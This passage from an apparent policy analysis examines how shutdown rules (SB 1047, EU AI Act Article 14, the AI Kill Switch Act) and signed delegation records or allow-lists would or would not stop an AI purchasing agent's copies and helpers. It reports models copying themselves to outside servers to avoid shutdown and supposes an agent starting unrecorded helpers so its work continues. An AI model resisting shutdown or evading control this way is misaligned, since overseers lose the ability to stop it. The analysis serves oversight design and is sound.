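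The wording on fine-tuned copies covers a copy fine-tuned with up to 3 × 10^25 operations, but only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, $10 million pays for 10^25. Read literally, the wording leaves out a copy fine-tuned for $1 million, though that copy would count again once somebody combined it with other software. The drafters probably didn't intend this, but a definition based on recorded facts can still have loopholes.

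The condition about control causes a more serious problem, and the bill's definitions don't include the term. The bill classed an escape of the model's weights as a safety incident, but an escaped copy on a stranger's server is no longer under the developer's control. The developer could therefore complete a full shutdown while that copy kept running. It is reasonable not to require developers to stop copies they can't reach, but the condition excludes the copy people would most want to stop.

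SB 1047 also required a developer's safety plan to address the possibility that somebody could use the model to "create another covered model" in a dangerous way, but its definition of shutdown did not address models that a model creates. If the model trained a small new model from scratch, that model would be neither a covered model nor a derivative, so a full shutdown could leave it running.

Suppose the purchasing agent runs on a covered model that the developer hosts. A full shutdown would stop the agent, its two copies, and every other customer's agents on the same model. It would not stop the script, the courier, or a negotiating model from another developer. According to Perez, SB 1047 extended the duty to operators of computing clusters, but only if the cluster could perform at least 10^20 operations a second, far more than the rented server that ranks purchasing plans. Stopping every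 customer's agents would be a grossly disproportionate response to overpriced air filters, but it may be acceptable in the disasters the bill was written for, such as mass casualties or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack. Even then, developers had to consider whether a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure.

### The stop button in the EU's AI Act

Once the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems apply, Article 14(4)(e) will require those systems to let a human overseer interrupt them "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" so that they "come to a halt in a safe state". High-risk uses include recruitment and credit scoring, so an agent that buys air filters is probably exempt, but it is still useful to apply the wording to it.

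The provision refers only to "the system", and in practice the provider has a lot of influence over what that covers. The provider writes the technical documentation, which must assess what human oversight the system needs, and the instructions that explain the oversight measures to users. If these documents describe an agent that runs in several copies, the button should presumably stop all of them, but they can't describe a script that the agent writes later.

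As Perez points out, the Act doesn't define a safe state. One could argue that the purchasing agent has not reached one while its script is still placing orders, so the overseer would have to deal with the script even though it isn't part of the system. But the phrase may mean only that the halt itself must not cause an accident, as when a crane stops without dropping its load. In that case the script could keep placing orders.

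The duty can also fall on a company that cannot carry it out. Under the Act, a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on the system or substantially modifies it. Suppose the property company sold its purchasing agent to other landlords under its own brand. It would have to supply the stop button, even though the model ran on the original developer's servers. The developer would have to cooperate and give it reasonable technical access, but Perez notes that these duties are meant to help certify the system, not stop it.

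The EU has a voluntary code of practice for the general-purpose models on which such systems run. It lists several possible sources of loss of human control, including self-replication and models "autonomously creating or improving AI models or AI systems". Like SB 1047, the code treats creation as a risk to assess, but this doesn't determine which created systems a stop must cover.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

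Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. Congress on 23 July 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November, and that Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the end of its term. Senator John Kennedy tried to advance a separate bill, the AI Emergency Button Act, by unanimous consent in September but failed, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026).

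Lieu and Moran's bill would cover AI systems whose development used more than $100 million of computing, if the company offering them to others earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. The company would have to be able to stop the model producing outputs, cut off users' access, suspend a particular account, user or "use pattern", and shut the system down. After a serious incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for disobeying. The company would have to confirm that it had carried out the order, and the Secretary would have to verify this, for example by sending an inspector, who would need to know what should have stopped.

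The bill doesn't mention copies or created agents, so their status depends on its general definitions. Its definition of an AI system includes any software or tool that "operates autonomously through the utilization of" AI. The simplest nightly script doesn't qualify, because it uses no AI when it runs, even though an AI wrote it. The version that sends each night's prices to a language model probably qualifies. It is less clear whether that version would meet the $100 million threshold, because a few lines of code cost almost nothing to develop, but the model they call may have cost far more.

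A copy of a covered model would also be covered, because developing it took the same computing as the original. Unlike SB 1047, the bill doesn't exclude a copy that has escaped the company's control. In the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), one of the bill's supporters, Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, cites tests in which models tried to copy themselves to outside servers to avoid shutdown. Under the bill, a system that gained unauthorised access to its own weights could count as out of control, which would allow the Secretary to issue an order. But the order goes to the company, which can't switch off a copy it can't reach, and the bill doesn't set out what the company should do about a copy that has already left.

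The power to suspend an account or a pattern of use suits the purchasing agent much better than a full shutdown. If the agent and its copies share an account with the model's provider, suspending that account would stop all three without affecting other customers. Stopping the negotiating model would take a separate order to its own provider. The bill does not cover the courier, but a company that receives an order must notify users where practicable, so the head of purchasing would probably hear about a suspension and could phone the courier.

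The bill also allows for work to continue after a shutdown. In writing the rules, the Secretary would have to consider measures such as moving an operation that depends on the AI to a backup or an earlier version of the same system. If the AI schedules ambulances, people want a successor to take over at once. A general legal definition of shutdown therefore can't require all the work to stop or rule out a successor continuing it.

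The bill excludes incidents during structured testing. Lieu's office presents the bill as a response to the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, among other events, but Broadband Breakfast points out that the attack began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. However, the bill defines adversarial testing as taking place in "a controlled environment", which the agents had left by the time they reached Hugging Face, so whether the bill applied may depend partly on where the test ended.

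### Forty instruments and six places to stop

Perez surveyed forty instruments for governing AI, including statutes, international agreements, technical standards and company policies. Several of the instruments are not yet in force. Only seven contain binding requirements to stop something: the EU AI Act, two Korean laws, two sets of Chinese rules, Vietnam's AI law and California's AI Transparency Act. Only the EU AI Act, the older Korean law and the Vietnamese law provide for stopping an AI system in operation. The other four provide for stopping a service or someone's use of one.

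California's AI Transparency Act shows how a boundary based on authority can work. A company that licenses an AI system to another must make sure the system can label its output as AI-generated. If it learns that a licensee has removed that ability, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee must stop using the system. The boundary is easy to check because a licence is a document with a named holder. It is also narrow, since the system keeps running for everyone else.

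None of the forty instruments provides for stopping an AI agent in several places at once, though Perez identifies at least six places where somebody could try:

- the model that produces the outputs
- the connections to tools and other services
- the server that runs the agent's program
- the servers that run the model
- the chips in those servers
- the power supply

Stopping an agent at any one of these six places may leave some activity running. If the provider stops the purchasing agent's model, an order the model has just issued may still go through. If an administrator blocks one supplier's website, the agent's program may try another. If the company switches off the server that runs the program, the model stays available to other callers, including a copy of the program on a different server. None of the six stops would cancel a message the courier has already read. Different firms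 often control these places, so even a principal with every right to stop the agent may need help from a cloud company and a model provider.

Perez also used two language models to classify reports of harm caused by AI. In 632 incidents, a stop was possible but didn't happen. In 506 of these (80%), nobody had the legal authority to order one. In incidents involving physical harm or AI agents, however, people usually lacked the technical ability. Perez advises caution about the 80% figure because it depends heavily on classifying deepfakes and similar content as a legal problem. Still, it fits the earlier point that authority and control can exist separately.

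### What developers ask of themselves and their models

Companies' own policies add little on stopping a system that is already running. Perez found that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework provide for delaying or withholding a model, but not for halting one in use. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework commits the company to halting further development when a model reaches a critical level of capability, until the company has specified adequate safeguards. Microsoft's 2022 Responsible AI Standard goes further by requiring that the people overseeing a system be able to understand when and how to interrupt it. But none of the four policies requires the developer to build a way to interrupt a system.

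These policies bind the company, but a developer can also train the model itself to follow rules. Anthropic does this with the rule in its constitution that Claude should comply with a genuine stop order. Copies of the model inherit such a rule with the trained weights, but the nightly script and another firm's model don't.

To cover the other helpers, such a duty would also have to require the model to make sure that whatever it creates or instructs can be stopped. This restates the 2015 requirement in ordinary language, as an instruction to the model. A capable model could probably apply it sensibly to the script and the courier, but anyone checking the model's behaviour would still have to decide which omissions were violations.

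OpenAI's framework instead relies on isolation and restricted permissions to deal with a model with bad aims. If a model has no permission to start a process, it doesn't matter whether that process would count as a subagent.

Accepting stop orders too readily is also dangerous. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator rights because a stranger had changed a display name to match the owner's. A supplier could impersonate the owner in the same way to stop a helper that was negotiating too low a price. Each helper therefore needs reliable records of who has authority over it, and those records could also show which helpers belong to the purchasing agent.

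### Identifiers and signed records

An identifier for an AI agent works like an employee number. The company could assign one to the purchasing agent, along with a secret cryptographic key for signing records. Whenever the agent gave a helper a task, it would sign a record listing the helper's identifier, the task, the permissions and an expiry date. A helper that passed on part of its task would sign a similar record. Anyone with the matching public key could check that the holder of the secret key signed the record and that nobody had changed it since.

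The company could then define the scope of its guarantee, S, with two rules:

- The purchasing agent is in S.
- If x is in S and x has signed a record delegating a task to y, then y is in S.

Nothing else is in S. Suppose the agent signs six records, covering its two copies, the script, the negotiation, the courier's errand and the search on the rented server. One copy then signs a seventh, for a second negotiation. S now has eight members: the agent, its six direct delegates and the second negotiation. A delegate should stay in S after its record expires, until somebody confirms that it has stopped, because a script may keep running after its permission ends.

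These rules leave out the supplier's sales bot, the bank and the payroll, because nobody in S delegated a task to them. Tests of agency couldn't distinguish the sales bot from the negotiating model, and the influence test ranked the bank above every helper. A record can also be more precise than the word "subagent" by listing a conversation instead of the model that conducts it, or an errand instead of the person who runs it, along with what stopping would mean in each case.

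Other documents can help an auditor check the list. The courier, the negotiating model and the rented server all cost money, so the auditor could look for payments with no matching entry. The script costs almost nothing to run, but its orders will appear in the supplier's account.

The table shows which helpers each rule would cover if the purchasing agent runs on a large model that the developer hosts, the negotiating model belongs to another developer, the script always places the same order, and the search is an ordinary program on a rented server. The entries for the EU AI Act apply only if the agent also counts as high-risk.

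| Rule | Copies | Nightly script | Negotiating model | Courier | Internal search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, full shutdown | Covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| EU AI Act, Article 14(4)(e) | Probably covered, if the documentation includes them | Depends on the meaning of "safe state" | Depends on the documentation | Not covered | Depends on the documentation |
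| AI Kill Switch Act | Covered | Not covered | Only by an order to its own provider | Not covered | Not covered |
| Signed delegation records | Covered, if recorded | Covered, if recorded | The negotiation is covered, if recorded | The errand is covered, if recorded | Covered, if recorded |

### What nobody recorded

Two auditors with the same signed records should arrive at the same list of helpers, which can't be expected of two people estimating influence. Relying on these records may be good enough if the agent cooperates and the company keeps them in order.

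But a signature can show that a record is genuine without showing that the set of records is complete. The purchasing agent might not record the nightly script because it treats the script as a file rather than a delegate. It might mention to a broker that the company always needs filters, and the broker might start buying on commission. An agent that wanted its work to continue could start a helper without signing anything, and that helper would be outside S by definition.

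Missing information can also make a stop too wide, as with the shared server that also runs the payroll. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Perez recounts that the company couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

The company could try to fix this with a rule that the agent must never create or instruct another agent without signing a record, but the agent would have to know which of its actions do that. Saving a file in the scheduler might count, and so might asking a supplier to "keep us stocked" or telling another buyer that prices are about to rise. The company therefore needs a definition of a subagent to decide what the agent must record, even though it adopted records to avoid defining one.

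### Forbidding by default

The best reply is to forbid everything except a list of permitted actions. Perez explains that this is technically possible because a model only produces a request to send an email, and a separate program with access to the email account sends it. The company can set up that program to refuse any request for an action that isn't on the list, however the request is worded.

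The purchasing agent's list of permitted actions might include asking twelve approved suppliers for prices, placing single orders up to a certain value, and starting at most two copies through a program that signs the records itself. Writing to the scheduler isn't on the list, so the agent can't set up the nightly script, and nobody has to decide whether the script would have been a subagent.

If nobody thought of a particular way of placing repeat orders, a shutdown procedure would miss it, but a list of permitted actions would forbid it. Perez favours this general kind of control, arguing that if no mechanism inside an agent can guarantee that it will stop, regulation has to rely on permissions and outside controls that don't need the agent's cooperation.

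This makes the agent less useful. It can't buy from a thirteenth supplier that offers a better price, or hire a courier when a delivery goes missing, until somebody adds an exception. If it asks for 60 exceptions a day and each takes two minutes to consider, the head of purchasing will spend two hours a day on them. Those decisions may also be poor, since Perez notes that people overseeing automated systems tend to defer to the machine even when it is wrong.

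The list also has to match what happens in practice. In the July 2026 incident, the agents communicated through a shared store of software components that they were supposed to read but not change.

Even a perfectly enforced list of permitted actions can allow an agent to create helpers if it includes something as flexible as email. The purchasing agent could send one sentence to an approved supplier and arrange a delivery every night for a year. Somebody therefore still has to consider what each permitted action might set in motion, but only for a dozen actions that a person can examine in advance, rather than for everything a capable agent might think of. The company could prevent standing orders by replacing free-form emails with a form for quantity, price and a single delivery date. But the agent could then no longer negotiate in its own words, which was a large part of the reason for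 using a language model.
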